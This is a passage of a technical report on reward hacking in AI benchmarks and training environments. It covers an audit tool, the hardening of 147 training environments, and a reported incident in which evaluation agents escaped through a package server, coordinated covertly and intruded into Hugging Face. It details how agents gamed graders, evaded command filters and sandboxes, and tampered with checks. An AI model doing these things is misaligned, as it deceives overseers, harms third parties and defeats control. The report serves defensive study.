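These results apply to the model, and a real environment may not match it. Amazon's engineers met the same limitation with TLA+. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes how they used it to find a flaw in the DynamoDB database that could lose data. The shortest sequence that triggered the flaw had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. But the engineers answered "we do not know" when colleagues asked how they knew that the code implemented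 the verified design.

The model might list the labels as visible only to the verifier while a mistake in the environment's file permissions lets the agent read them. TLC's result would still be correct for the model. The model also treats a handed-over object as a single unit, so it cannot represent a harmful setting inside a patch, and it treats the public web as open to everyone. It seems to miss both of the opening exploits because of these simplifications, which is why BenchShield adds other kinds of analysis.

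In one SkillsBench task, an agent used an exploit that lies far outside the state-machine model. The agent had to plan city districts for the game Civilization VI, but it had no permission to write to the folder for finished work. It found that the service managing its container accepted commands from inside the container without a password, and it used the service to write the answer to the folder with administrator rights. The verifier rejected the file, so the agent received no reward. The service belongs to the sandbox provider, and no file in the task mentions it. Every benchmark that uses the same configuration has the same flaw.

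### Following influence towards the score

*Taint analysis* is a security method that marks untrusted data and tracks everything the data affects. In the web shop, the analysis would mark the customer's surname as tainted. If the server pasted the surname into a database command, the command would become tainted too, and the analysis would raise an alarm before the command ran.

BenchShield does this for a task's files, programs and permissions. It tracks four kinds of influence. The agent's control must not reach the verifier's resources or the source of the score. Protected information flows in the opposite direction and must not reach the agent. A failure must not turn into a pass, and leftovers from one attempt must not reach the next. For the Lean task, the analysis runs as follows:

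1. The agent writes the patch, which therefore carries a label for agent control.
2. The patch passes to the verifier. The task permits this, but the label stays because a patch can contain code and settings.
3. The verifier rebuilds the project from the patch, so the agent's control reaches the checker's settings. BenchShield reports I2 and I3.
4. The framework reads the score from the verifier's own output, so I4 holds.

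To do this, BenchShield needs a description of what each resource is for. It drafts one from the task's files, and the task author completes the parts that depend on the task's purpose. In the description for the billing task, only the verifier may access the labels, but the agent may access the records. The agent may also use the network, except to access the published copy of the labels. A reviewer must still decide whether the groups came from the records or from the labels.

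Some flows are not visible in a program's structure, for instance when a setup file happens to contain the answer. Language models look for these and can add flows to the analysis, but they cannot delete any, so a model's mistake can cause a false alarm without hiding a path that BenchShield has already found.

Tracking the agent's actions is not enough when the submission carries out the exploit later. In one task, the agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The program contained a function that rewrote the verifier's robot model to make its parts weigh almost nothing, so that nearly any movement would pass the physics checks. The model file changed only when the verifier ran the submission, which makes the verifier something like a confused deputy (CWE-441). BenchShield identified the exploit only because a language model read the submitted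 program and its earlier drafts, in which the agent had corrected the function so that it would find the file during verification.

### What agents did in 456 recorded runs

To find out how agents exploit scoring in practice, BenchShield draws on runs from three benchmarks: 23,648 from SkillsBench, 7,834 from ClawsBench (which tests office agents in simulated workplaces), and runs from the automatic checks that Terminal-Bench 3.0's maintainers perform on their tasks. Three people independently reviewed each of 456 selected runs with complete records. Of these, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking, in 419 separate episodes. An episode counts even if the attempt failed.

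The 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the developers selected the runs. SkillsBench and ClawsBench contributed only 62 of the hacking runs, or 0.2% of the 31,482 available. That share is a minimum, since nobody reviewed most of the others. The remaining 252 came from Terminal-Bench 3.0. Terminal-Bench's review process includes runs by a "cheating agent", so some of these agents were presumably told to cheat. CAISI checked ordinary runs on 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, for one kind of cheating, which was solving a task with an answer from the internet. It found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

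In 110 of the corpus's 419 episodes, the weakness that let the agent in differed from the one that affected the outcome, and in 106 of these the two belonged to different classes. The most common combination, with 24 episodes, began with control of something the verifier relied on (I2) and ended with a score from an untrusted source (I4). Another 21 began the same way and ended with a failure that counted as a pass (I5). An auditor who examined each weakness separately might dismiss both as harmless, but fixing either one would stop the exploit. The other 309 episodes had no such pair of distinct weaknesses, so exploits that combined two classes made up only about a quarter of the corpus.

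Agents usually did some legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. A monitor that checked only the opening steps would have missed most exploits.

The reviewers also recorded what made each exploit possible. The most common cause they could classify was that the agent could write to something the verifier treated as authoritative. But 43% of the causes fitted none of their categories. About half of those involved attempts to exploit a weakness the agent had imagined, such as a file the verifier never read.

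In another fifth of the unclassified cases, the verifier loads the agent's output with pickle, a pattern missing from BenchShield's taxonomy. MITRE's catalogue does list it, as unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), and Claude Opus 5 exploited it in Incident-Arena. Separating the verifier does not remove the problem and may even make it more likely, because the agent's work then has to be passed as a file. For example, Terminal-Bench 3.0's tasks hand over machine learning models in the `.pt` format, which uses pickle. A verifier can load such a file safely only if it restricts what the file may contain. The alternative `.safetensors` format, which some tasks use, stores plain data.

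### Finding exploit paths before a run

BenchShield tested whether its analysis could find these exploits from the task's files alone, and compared that analysis with BenchJack's scan. Both tools received the same files and used the same model, Claude Opus 5. BenchJack did not build exploits in this test.

| Benchmark | Tool | Full chains found | Exact channel found | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
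| SkillsBench | BenchJack | 25% | 27% | $3.34 |
| | BenchShield | 88% | 67% | $2.15 |
| ClawsBench | BenchJack | 94% | 56% | $2.04 |
| | BenchShield | 100% | 78% | $1.91 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | BenchJack | 23% | 16% | $5.91 |
| | BenchShield | 77% | 43% | $2.05 |

Finding a full chain means identifying the right condition for every link. Finding the exact channel also means identifying what the agent used, such as a particular file. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, BenchShield identified the right channel in fewer than half of cases, so a developer would often know what kind of weakness to look for but not where.

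The percentages combine five audits of each task. A single BenchShield audit found 66% of full chains on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 73% on SkillsBench. The 100% on ClawsBench is the least informative result because its 12 tasks are variations on one environment.

The comparison also favours BenchShield in two ways. First, BenchJack reports findings in its own eight classes, which the developers had to translate into I1 to I7, and many findings were too general to translate. Second, recall ignores false alarms, so a tool that reported all seven conditions on every task would score highly, and BenchShield does report more conditions per task than BenchJack. The gap is still large on two of the three benchmarks, which fits the suspicion that a fixed list of known flaws misses exploits unlike earlier ones.

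### Exposure and use

A path in the task's files that lets an agent cheat doesn't show that a particular agent did, so BenchShield gives each run one of four verdicts. *Checked* means the evidence satisfies the conditions BenchShield tested. *VectorExposed* means an exploit was available but nothing shows that the agent used it. *AgentViolation* means the agent attempted or used an exploit. *Inconclusive* means evidence is missing or contradictory.

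For this, BenchShield compares records of the run with its model. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe a similar tool that Amazon uses on its cloud services, which checks the logs of a running system against the formal model of its design. This partly answers the question that the earlier Amazon engineers could not, but only for the behaviour that the logs capture. BenchShield's record also has gaps, because it reconstructs what the agent did from the commands the agent issued. It would miss a program that opened a raw network connection.

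The developers tested the verdicts on 144 runs. The honest runs on safe tasks replayed reference solutions, and the exploit runs replayed recorded attacks. On tasks with an available exploit, a live agent received guidance towards the honest solution.

| Type of run | Runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exploit available | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, exploit available | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
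| Exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 121 of the 126 runs on which it reached a verdict (96%), and in 84% of all runs, counting the inconclusive ones. It never marked an exploit as Checked, but it wrongly flagged the agent in three of the 40 honest runs on exploitable tasks where it reached a verdict. If a developer cancelled the reward every time BenchShield flagged the agent, those three runs would be false rejections.

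A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result did far worse, with an accuracy of 36%. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Random guessing would be right about half the time if the sample was evenly split, as the error rates suggest, so missing information alone probably doesn't explain the low accuracy. The model may have defined cheating differently from the reviewers, who counted failed attempts, or the sample may have contained unusually misleading runs. Bercovich and colleagues' judge did much better, so the 36% is probably weak evidence about transcript monitoring in general. The two accuracy figures also come from different sets of runs.

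Cost would limit how often a developer could use the full analysis in training. A verdict that uses language models costs $5 to $10 per run, so analyzing a single batch the size of MiMo's would cost $125,000 to $250,000. That is 5 to 10% of the cost of the larger model's entire reinforcement learning run. The structural check needs no language model and takes less than two minutes, so a developer could apply it to every attempt and use the full analysis only on a sample.

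### How much isolation can remove

BenchShield also examines which exploits would become impossible if a benchmark isolated the agent better. It assesses six protections, one at a time, using the 178 task packages in which reviewers had found hacking.

| Protection | Exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Run the verifier in a separate environment | 82–95% of affected tasks on each of I1 to I4, and some on I6 |
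| Hide the verifier's files until scoring | Most of what separation removes on I1 |
| Run the agent without administrator rights | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Make the task's files read-only | A third on I2 |
| Restrict system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| Block outgoing network connections | 2% |

Separation is the best single measure. Its main drawback is that the task's author must plan for it. In Harbor, running processes do not carry over to the verifier's sandbox, so a task that ends with a working server needs a different kind of check. For tasks with several steps, Harbor can give each step its own verifier sandbox.

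The percentages probably overstate how well separation would work against a determined agent. The developers worked out which recorded routes each protection would close, but they did not run agents under the new protections, so they could not observe whether agents would switch to other routes. It is also unclear how much Terminal-Bench 3.0, which supplied 146 of the 178 packages, would still gain from separation, because the released version already separates its verifier. The runs came from checks on its tasks, so some may predate that separation.

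The low figure for blocking the network also depends on the corpus, where most exploits were local. On the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0, reward hacking most often meant looking up a solution online, according to the maintainers' leaderboard announcement. The maintainers later removed two tasks from version 4.0 because the solutions were public. For tasks like these, or the billing task, restricting the network could have a much larger effect than 2%.

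None of the six protections removed any exposure on I5 or I7, because isolation controls who can reach the verifier, while these two conditions depend on how the verifier interprets what it receives. Failing open is usually easy to fix by giving reward only after an explicit success. Deciding how to handle crashes that are not the agent's fault is harder. Scoring them as zero penalises honest attempts, but leaving them out of training would let an agent escape a bad score by causing a crash, much like the "denial of evaluation" exploits in Thaman's benchmark.

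The intent gap has no comparable repair. Shortcuts of this kind and control of the verifier's resources were the two most common types of exploit on Terminal-Bench 3.0. In one such shortcut, the agent had to write a program that grades mathematics answers, run a small language model on a set of problems, and report the model's accuracy. The agent wrote a grader that looked up the expected verdict in the memory of the program calling it, and built the results file from the correct answers without running the model. Its recorded actions broke none of the conditions I1 to I6, because it wrote only the files that the task required.

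## Hardening 147 environments during a training run

The hacker-fixer loop repairs a verifier before any model trains against it. General Reasoning, the company behind *Avalon-M1*, also had to repair environments while a model was training in them. The model trained for 200 steps in 147 environments, which ranged from software projects to trading simulations and games. It worked in groups of up to nine agents that shared a workspace.

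The developers had audited the environments before the run. During the run, they merged another 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories and changed the sandbox platform and the shared software that connects environments to the trainer. Almost all the environments from other teams caused problems. SWE-rebench V2, a collection of repair tasks, included the names of hidden tests in its feedback to the agent. R2E-Gym had tasks with empty problem statements, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K, a set of command-line tasks, lacked reference programs that they needed.

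### Audits every one to three days

The developers ran an audit every one to three days. Each covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, far too many to read, so the audit reduced every session to a record of its tool results, errors and reason for ending. It then applied four kinds of check:

- Some rules should hold in every environment. For example, a session should have only one final result, and the environment should accept nothing after it.
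- The share of sessions lost to crashes shows whether an environment is working at all.
- Certain commands and outputs suggest an exploit, such as reading the grader's files, asking Git for later commits or downloading from a code-hosting site.
- A large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score suggests that a constant answer earns it. The developers also reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions in each environment and examined what it did.

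The first check models a session as a state machine with two states, open and finished. Only an open session may produce a result. This rule doesn't depend on the task, so one check can cover both a SQL engine and a cricket-betting simulation.

The third check produces many false alarms. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes rules that flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts, but a language-model judge confirmed hacking in only 31 of those flagged. The false alarms included ordinary debugging with Git and adding regression tests. Cancelling the reward for every match would have penalised nearly 17 unconfirmed attempts for each confirmed one. General Reasoning's developers checked every finding against the raw logs before acting on it.

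The fourth check is more likely to catch exploits that produce unusually high scores. Both the search for clusters and the review of the top three sessions could miss an exploit that produces an ordinary score in a different way each time.

### What the audits found

The table gives the number of environments in which the developers merged at least one fix of each kind. The third column is an interpretation.

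| Flaw | Typical case | Closest weakness | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacks** | | | |
| Reference leakage | Feedback or an error message contains the answer | Information exposure (CWE-200) | 60 |
| Constant-answer floors | "Always fail" earns much of the score | None; the scoring rule is wrong | 16 |
| Delegation | A program written "from scratch" calls an existing one | Unverified origin (CWE-345) | 15 |
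| Recoverable solutions | The fix is in the Git history or on the network | Information exposure (CWE-538) | 14 |
| Reward design | Reward rises with the number of tool calls | None; this is the intent gap | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stores the expected outputs | None; the tests are too predictable | 2 |
| **Health and grading** | | | |
| Session-killing failures | The sandbox runs out of memory | Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | 49 |
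| Repeat submissions | The environment grades the same session twice | Unenforced single action (CWE-837) | 48 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | The reference answer is wrong | Not a security flaw | 34 |
| Early endings | Input that earns no grade ends the session | Unenforced workflow (CWE-841) | 24 |
| Concurrency | Two agents use the same file or grader at once | Race condition (CWE-362) | 24 |
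| Hidden results and false positives | A check blocks an honest program | Not a security flaw | 23 |
| Model-judge failures | The judge replies without a verdict | Unhandled unusual condition (CWE-754) | 11 |
| Task lists | The list contains empty prompts | Not a security flaw | 3 |

The categories overlap, so the counts can't be added to get a total. Unlike the other counts, the 48 for repeat submissions includes every environment that adopted a new version of the shared software that blocks second grading, whether or not an agent had ever submitted twice.

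Even so, faults in the order and number of steps are more prominent here than in the benchmark audits. None of BenchJack's eight classes covered unenforced workflows, perhaps because a benchmark usually collects only one submission. In these environments, an agent could submit several times, and nine agents could submit at once. A workflow fuzzer that repeats and interleaves submissions should find such faults before training.

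Reference leakage was the most common reward hack, affecting about 40% of the environments. Most of it came from text that developers had added to be helpful. An error message meant to help an agent correct its submission might quote the expected answer, or a tool might return metadata intended only for the trainer along with its result. Results now contain only correctness, scores and counts.

Many of the other repairs prevent honest work from being scored as failure. If an environment crashes, the trainer can drop the session or retry it, but if a broken grader returns zero, the trainer treats the zero as a real failure and makes the agent's behaviour less likely. *Avalon-M1* points out that these false zeros tend to follow particular kinds of behaviour, so they push training in a consistent direction instead of averaging out.

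### Checks that the agents could not rewrite

The agents' shared shell had administrator rights and ran under gVisor, software that separates the programs in a sandbox from the host's operating system. The shell could not set the clock, trace other processes or interfere with other users' programs, but it could rewrite almost anything else in the sandbox, including the compiler, the inputs to be graded and the program that ran the agents' commands. The developers therefore exclude everything in the sandbox from their trusted base.

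Reference answers moved to the server that runs the environment, and hidden tests now enter the sandbox only when grading begins. The server now also checks for tampering. Before the agents start, it fetches a list of the compiler's files and the inputs to be graded, with the time each file last changed. It fetches the list again around grading and compares the two. Linux keeps two relevant times for each file. An agent can set the *modification time* to any value, but the system updates the *change time* itself, and falsifying that would require control of the clock. The comparison therefore still reveals a file that an agent has swapped and backdated.

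The developers considered several simpler designs and rejected them:

- **Hashing the checking tools.** A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and a replaced tool would have a different one. But a program in the same sandbox has to compute the hash, and an agent could replace that program too. Uploading a clean checker has the same problem, because the agent controls the shell that starts it.
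- **Building and grading on the environment server.** Tampering with the sandbox would then achieve nothing. However, the agent's code would run next to the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that other sessions share.
- **Relying on isolation while the program runs.** A restricted account or a separate sandbox limits what a program can do. It doesn't reveal that the program already contains a table of answers.
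- **Refusing to grade if isolation fails.** An agent could break the isolation on purpose and end the session with an error instead of a bad grade. The environments now record such a failure and continue.

The last decision means a program may run with less protection than the designer intended. The developers accept this because they treat run-time isolation as an extra layer and rely on other checks for the score.

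The file comparison still partly shares the problem with hashing, because the server compares the two lists but ordinary tools inside the sandbox produce them. Replacing one of these tools would change the list, which includes the tools' own directories, but an agent that replaced several together could hide the change. The developers never saw this happen, and a log of every command, kept outside the sandbox, would let them find it afterwards.

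Agents probed the platform in 25 environments. One was a hacking exercise, where they did so in 23 of 146 sessions. Some agents ended their own sessions by moving system libraries or trying to kill the process that ran their commands. The developers found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

### From version history to the network

Several sets of repair tasks had the same history leak as SWE-bench. One of them, SWE-smith, had a simpler version. Its builders inserted each bug as an uncommitted change, so `git diff` showed the bug and one more command removed it.

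Of the 2,698 coding tasks that Xiaomi released with MiMo, 519 still had the reference implementation on the repository's main branch, where one Git command exposes it. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi cleaned and attacked its environments before training, so either the released tasks differ from those in its own run, or both the clean-up and the attacker missed this leak.

General Reasoning's developers rebuilt each repository so that an agent could not reach anything after the starting commit. In an audit after this change, agents downloaded the repository or the published fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions on OpenSWE, another set of repair tasks. Those 24 sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the other 42, so the new exploit was used in sessions that earned about 87% of the sample's total reward. Some of them might have succeeded without downloading anything, since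 the agents chose when to download. But with so little reward elsewhere, training would mostly have taught the model to use GitHub.

The same displacement occurred in an unrelated run. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that Alibaba's developers removed branches, tags and links to the original repository from their training tasks. Later in training, agents restored the link with `git remote add` or downloaded the project with `git clone` and `curl`. Agents may use the network more often than the Git history when both are available. In Jain's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the Git history in 9%.

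Alibaba's developers responded by blocking any command that contained both a repository link and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. They inspected attempts by hand and concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the exploits. However, the rule checks only the text of a command, not the network traffic it produces. A script could get around it by assembling the address from pieces, and so could a `pip` command that installs a newer release of the library, since that doesn't require a repository link.

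General Reasoning disabled network access where it could. Other tasks need to download packages or trained models, so for those the developers put the rules in a proxy, a server outside the sandbox through which all its traffic must pass. Each rule allows or denies requests by host, path and HTTP method (the part of a web request that distinguishes, for example, fetching a page from sending data). For the date-library task, a suitable list might be:

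1. Deny every path on the package registry that belongs to the date library or a copy of it.
2. Allow requests to fetch any other package from the registry.
3. Deny everything else.

The order matters because the second rule would otherwise let the agent download the next release, which contains the fix. A real case in SWE-rebench V2 was harder to spot. The public server for Go packages supplies any later commit of a project, and copies of the project under other owners' names contain the same releases. The developers had to deny access to all of these before allowing the rest of the server.

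The proxy decrypts encrypted connections so that it can check the path of each request as well as the host. An environment can also use one set of rules while it installs the task and switch to stricter ones before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old rules. When the proxy refuses a request, it immediately returns the reason so that an honest agent doesn't wait for a blocked download.

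*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents for long tasks, warns that developers often direct traffic to a proxy with settings inside the sandbox, where an agent can delete them. The network itself has to block connections that bypass the proxy, as it did in both projects. Blocking can also cause false rejections. *Arctic-SWE* reports that nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that contact outside websites, so even the reference fix fails when the sandbox is offline. Its developers removed those nine tasks from their evaluation.

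### A C compiler with a table of answers

In one family of environments, the agents had to build a complete system, such as a database engine or a compiler, from scratch in a given language, and hidden tests then ran the result. In the first exploit the developers found, a database server supposedly written in Rust started a second server written in Python. Another group of agents wrote a C compiler whose output called gcc, the standard compiler.

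Tests of behaviour can't detect a borrowed program, because it behaves correctly. The developers decided that "from scratch" describes a program's source and how it was built, so they moved the check to the build. For Rust, the build now runs offline with a fixed compiler and links only to approved libraries. It rejects code that could bypass the language's safety rules and finished programs that can start other programs.

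A submission can pass all these checks without containing a real compiler. The sandbox for the C task deliberately included the test programs, as well as gcc, which the task needed for the last stages of turning code into a runnable program. An agent could therefore run gcc on every test program and store the results. The environment's author had foreseen this, so graded each submission on altered copies of the programs, with different variable names and spacing.

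One agent worked out what the alterations left unchanged. Consider a line from a test program and its altered copy:

`int total = 2;`

`int  x7=2;`

Replacing every name with a placeholder and removing the spacing reduces both lines to the same sequence: `int`, a name, `=`, `2`, `;`. The agent's program reduced each test program this way, hashed the sequence and used the hash to look up the stored result. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler.

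The developers then changed the sequence itself by rewriting numbers in another notation, adding unnecessary brackets and inserting empty statements, so that the line above might become `int x7 = (0x2);;`. The table now failed on 98.6% of the altered programs. An agent could in principle learn to undo these changes too, by a more thorough reduction. *Avalon-M1* describes freshly generated programs as the complete fix, since a table cannot contain the answer to a program generated after the agent built the table.

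### A graphics driver that always reported failure

In another environment, the agents had to write a graphics driver. The driver had to compile shaders, the small programs that calculate what appears on a screen. Some of the test shaders were deliberately invalid, and the driver was supposed to reject them. In the visible test set, rejection was the correct result for 93% of the compilation cases.

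A driver that rejected every shader therefore passed nearly all of these cases, even though it could not compile anything. The three highest scores were between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each came from this trick. The trick alone was worth roughly 0.6, while the best legitimate driver scored 0.37 in total. An environment involving an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers, had a similar fault. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best legitimate score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

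The developers replaced many of these scores with ones that subtract what a guesser would earn. For tasks that separate valid from invalid inputs, they used a statistic called Youden's J:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of valid shaders that the driver accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of invalid ones it accepts. J is zero for a driver that rejects everything (0 − 0) or accepts everything (1 − 1). It is also zero on average for a driver that accepts shaders at random with probability p, because both rates then average p. A driver gets a positive score only if it accepts a larger share of valid shaders than of invalid ones.

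The following table applies this to an invented test set of seven valid and 93 invalid shaders:

| Driver | Valid shaders accepted | Invalid shaders accepted | Share of correct verdicts | Product of pass rates | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 7 | 0 of 93 | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | Half | Half | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest but imperfect | 5 of 7 | 20 of 93 | 78% | 0.56 | 0.50 |

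Scoring by correct verdicts ranks the useless driver above the honest one. One environment for testing cryptographic software multiplied the pass rates on valid and invalid inputs, which removes the advantage of a constant answer. But random guessing still gets a quarter of the marks, because it is right about half the time on each kind of input. The developers calculated that it would have scored about 12,200 in that environment, eight times as much as a partial reference solution.

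A guesser's J is zero only on average. With seven valid shaders, a coin-flipper's J would typically land about 0.2 above or below zero, so some guesses would earn a sizable reward by luck. Negative scores for unlucky guesses balance these out. If the scoring code rounded negative values up to zero, the guesser would earn about 0.08 on average, which would restore a smaller version of the floor. J also gives the seven valid shaders as much weight as the 93 invalid ones, which makes the score noisier. It measures only whether the driver accepts a shader, not whether the shader draws the right picture.

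In some machine learning tasks, predicting the average value every time earned a high score, so the developers changed the scoring so that this strategy earned zero. In a chemistry task, the agent had to propose ingredients for a given molecule, and the grader measured how closely they resembled the true ones. Submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67, above the average for honest wrong answers. To catch such cases early, the developers wrote permanent tests that check that an empty answer, a constant answer, and programs that always pass or always fail all score about zero.

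### Flaws that the code did not reveal

*Avalon-M1* reports that many kinds of flaw were first found in training sessions rather than in code review, though it gives no separate counts for the two. The individual cases suggest why. The Rust tasks, for example, included a jail, a restricted space for running the finished program, which should have kept the fake database server away from Python. The jail could not start under gVisor, and the grader silently ran the program with full administrator rights instead, which is an example of failing open (CWE-636). A reviewer reading the code would have seen a call to a standard isolation tool. The flaw became visible only when an agent's program did something the jail should have prevented.

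A reviewer would also have found the driver's scoring code reasonable, because the fault was the proportion of invalid shaders in the data. The altered C programs looked like a sensible defence until an agent found a way round them.

Reference leakage, by contrast, can be found without running an agent. A reviewer, or a taint analysis like BenchShield's, could trace the stored answer from the server to the feedback text. A fuzzer could also submit wrong answers and search the replies for the right one. Because the leakage affected 60 environments, checking for it would probably have saved the developers more work than any other check.

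Sessions show only what agents happen to try. The developers found the coin-flipping exploit by simulation and the co-ordinated replacement of tools by reasoning about what an administrator could do.

Neither method can settle whether a model is using hindsight. In an environment where agents bet on past cricket matches, their bets won 61.8% of the time, against the 57.5% implied by the odds. The model may have remembered some results from its earlier training on text. For an insurance simulation, the developers altered the historical storms slightly so that the model could not recognise the year.

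### No comparison without the fixes

General Reasoning did not train a second copy of the model in the unrepaired environments, so the effect of the 305 fixes on the finished model is unknown. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, but some or all of that gain might have occurred without the fixes. Comparing earlier and later parts of the run would not help much, because the developers also added environments during it, changed how often each one appeared and raised the time limit from two hours to just over five.

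*Arctic-SWE* shows what can happen without one of the fixes, removing later Git history. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model on repair tasks that still contained that history. About 5% of attempts used a Git command that reached beyond the starting commit at step 10, and 99% did by step 200. The leak added 0.30 to average reward, enough to make it the dominant exploit on those tasks.

In an earlier run, the developers meant to remove the repository history, but it was not removed and nothing reported an error. They discovered this after 240 steps. Before each attempt, their system now checks that no branches, tags or links to the original project remain in the repository, whether or not the clean-up command reported success.

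## Two incidents in which agents reached systems outside the task

A sandbox without internet access usually still has to call a few services, such as a software package repository and the server that runs the language model. Network rules like General Reasoning's control which services the sandbox can contact, but not what those services do on an agent's behalf. In two incidents in 2026, agents reached the internet through a permitted service.

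### From a cybersecurity evaluation to an intrusion

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called the *flag*. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies, so it had internet access.

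The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team notices such access at about this time |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run become administrators of Artifactory |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but they let it continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory and reports a flaw to JFrog |
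| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the intrusion and say so publicly |

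The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

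The agents were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found one another through a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to test a trick for the others, which a designer would not expect if they assumed that each agent pursues only its own reward.

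### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal ExploitGym's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first statement. Wijk and colleagues (two from METR and one from Redwood Research) conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Their evidence is more direct because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from actions. However, Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

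The agents could already produce the flags. ExploitGym computes each flag from task details and a key, and the agents worked out from public material that the default key was probably still in use. One agent confirmed this by capturing a real flag. But ExploitGym's paper describes a check for whether the agent used the specified vulnerability, so the agents expected a computed flag to fail. They hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how to get past the check.

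OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting a computed flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

ExploitGym therefore had two flaws of its own before any agent left the sandbox. Using a default key is a weakness listed in MITRE's catalogue (CWE-1394), and a private key would have fixed it with little effort. The missing check left an intent gap. The verifier tested for the flag, but the benchmark was meant to measure whether the agent could exploit a particular vulnerability.

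Impossible tasks also encouraged agents to look for another way to pass. According to Wijk and colleagues, the specified vulnerability can't yield the flag in an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Builders of training environments can drop tasks that no solver passes, but this is harder for a benchmark of advanced abilities, since an unsolved task may just be too difficult for current models.

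OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one environment, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own output with that of a hidden original. It found a way into the system that held the original, copied the code and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site had no such function. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time, and this also earned a reward.

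Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the intrusion. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the intrusion, and the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover that question, so OpenAI's account is the only one.

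### The controls that failed

The next table matches each missing or failed control with the closest entry in MITRE's catalogue. OpenAI identifies the request forgery and the template injection, but the other matches are interpretations.

| Control | What went wrong | Closest weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what a shared service will fetch | Artifactory contacted outside addresses for the agents | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) |
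| Keep separate runs apart | Agents read and wrote messages in the same store | Improper isolation (CWE-653) |
| Give each run only the access it needs | Many runs shared one credential, which also let them write files | Unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) |
| Verify administrators' credentials | Artifactory accepted a forged one | Improper signature verification (CWE-347) |
| Keep users' credentials secret | Working Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset | Insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522) |
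| Treat uploaded data as untrusted | Datasets made Hugging Face's servers run commands | Template injection (CWE-1336) |

JFrog did not know about the flaws in Artifactory that let the agents out, so OpenAI could not have installed a fix in advance. OpenAI could have limited the damage with a firewall that let Artifactory contact only package registries. That would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face even after they found a flaw in Artifactory.

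The repairs of 5 and 6 July led agents to switch to other methods. OpenAI removed the shared credential and blocked the route to administrator rights, but within two days agents were using another flaw to reach the internet. They also started a new message board that required no credential, writing their messages in folder names.

Monitoring failed too. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time of the July outage, although an internal team had seen an agent using one in May and responders had identified one on 27 June. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

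### Web access through the model server

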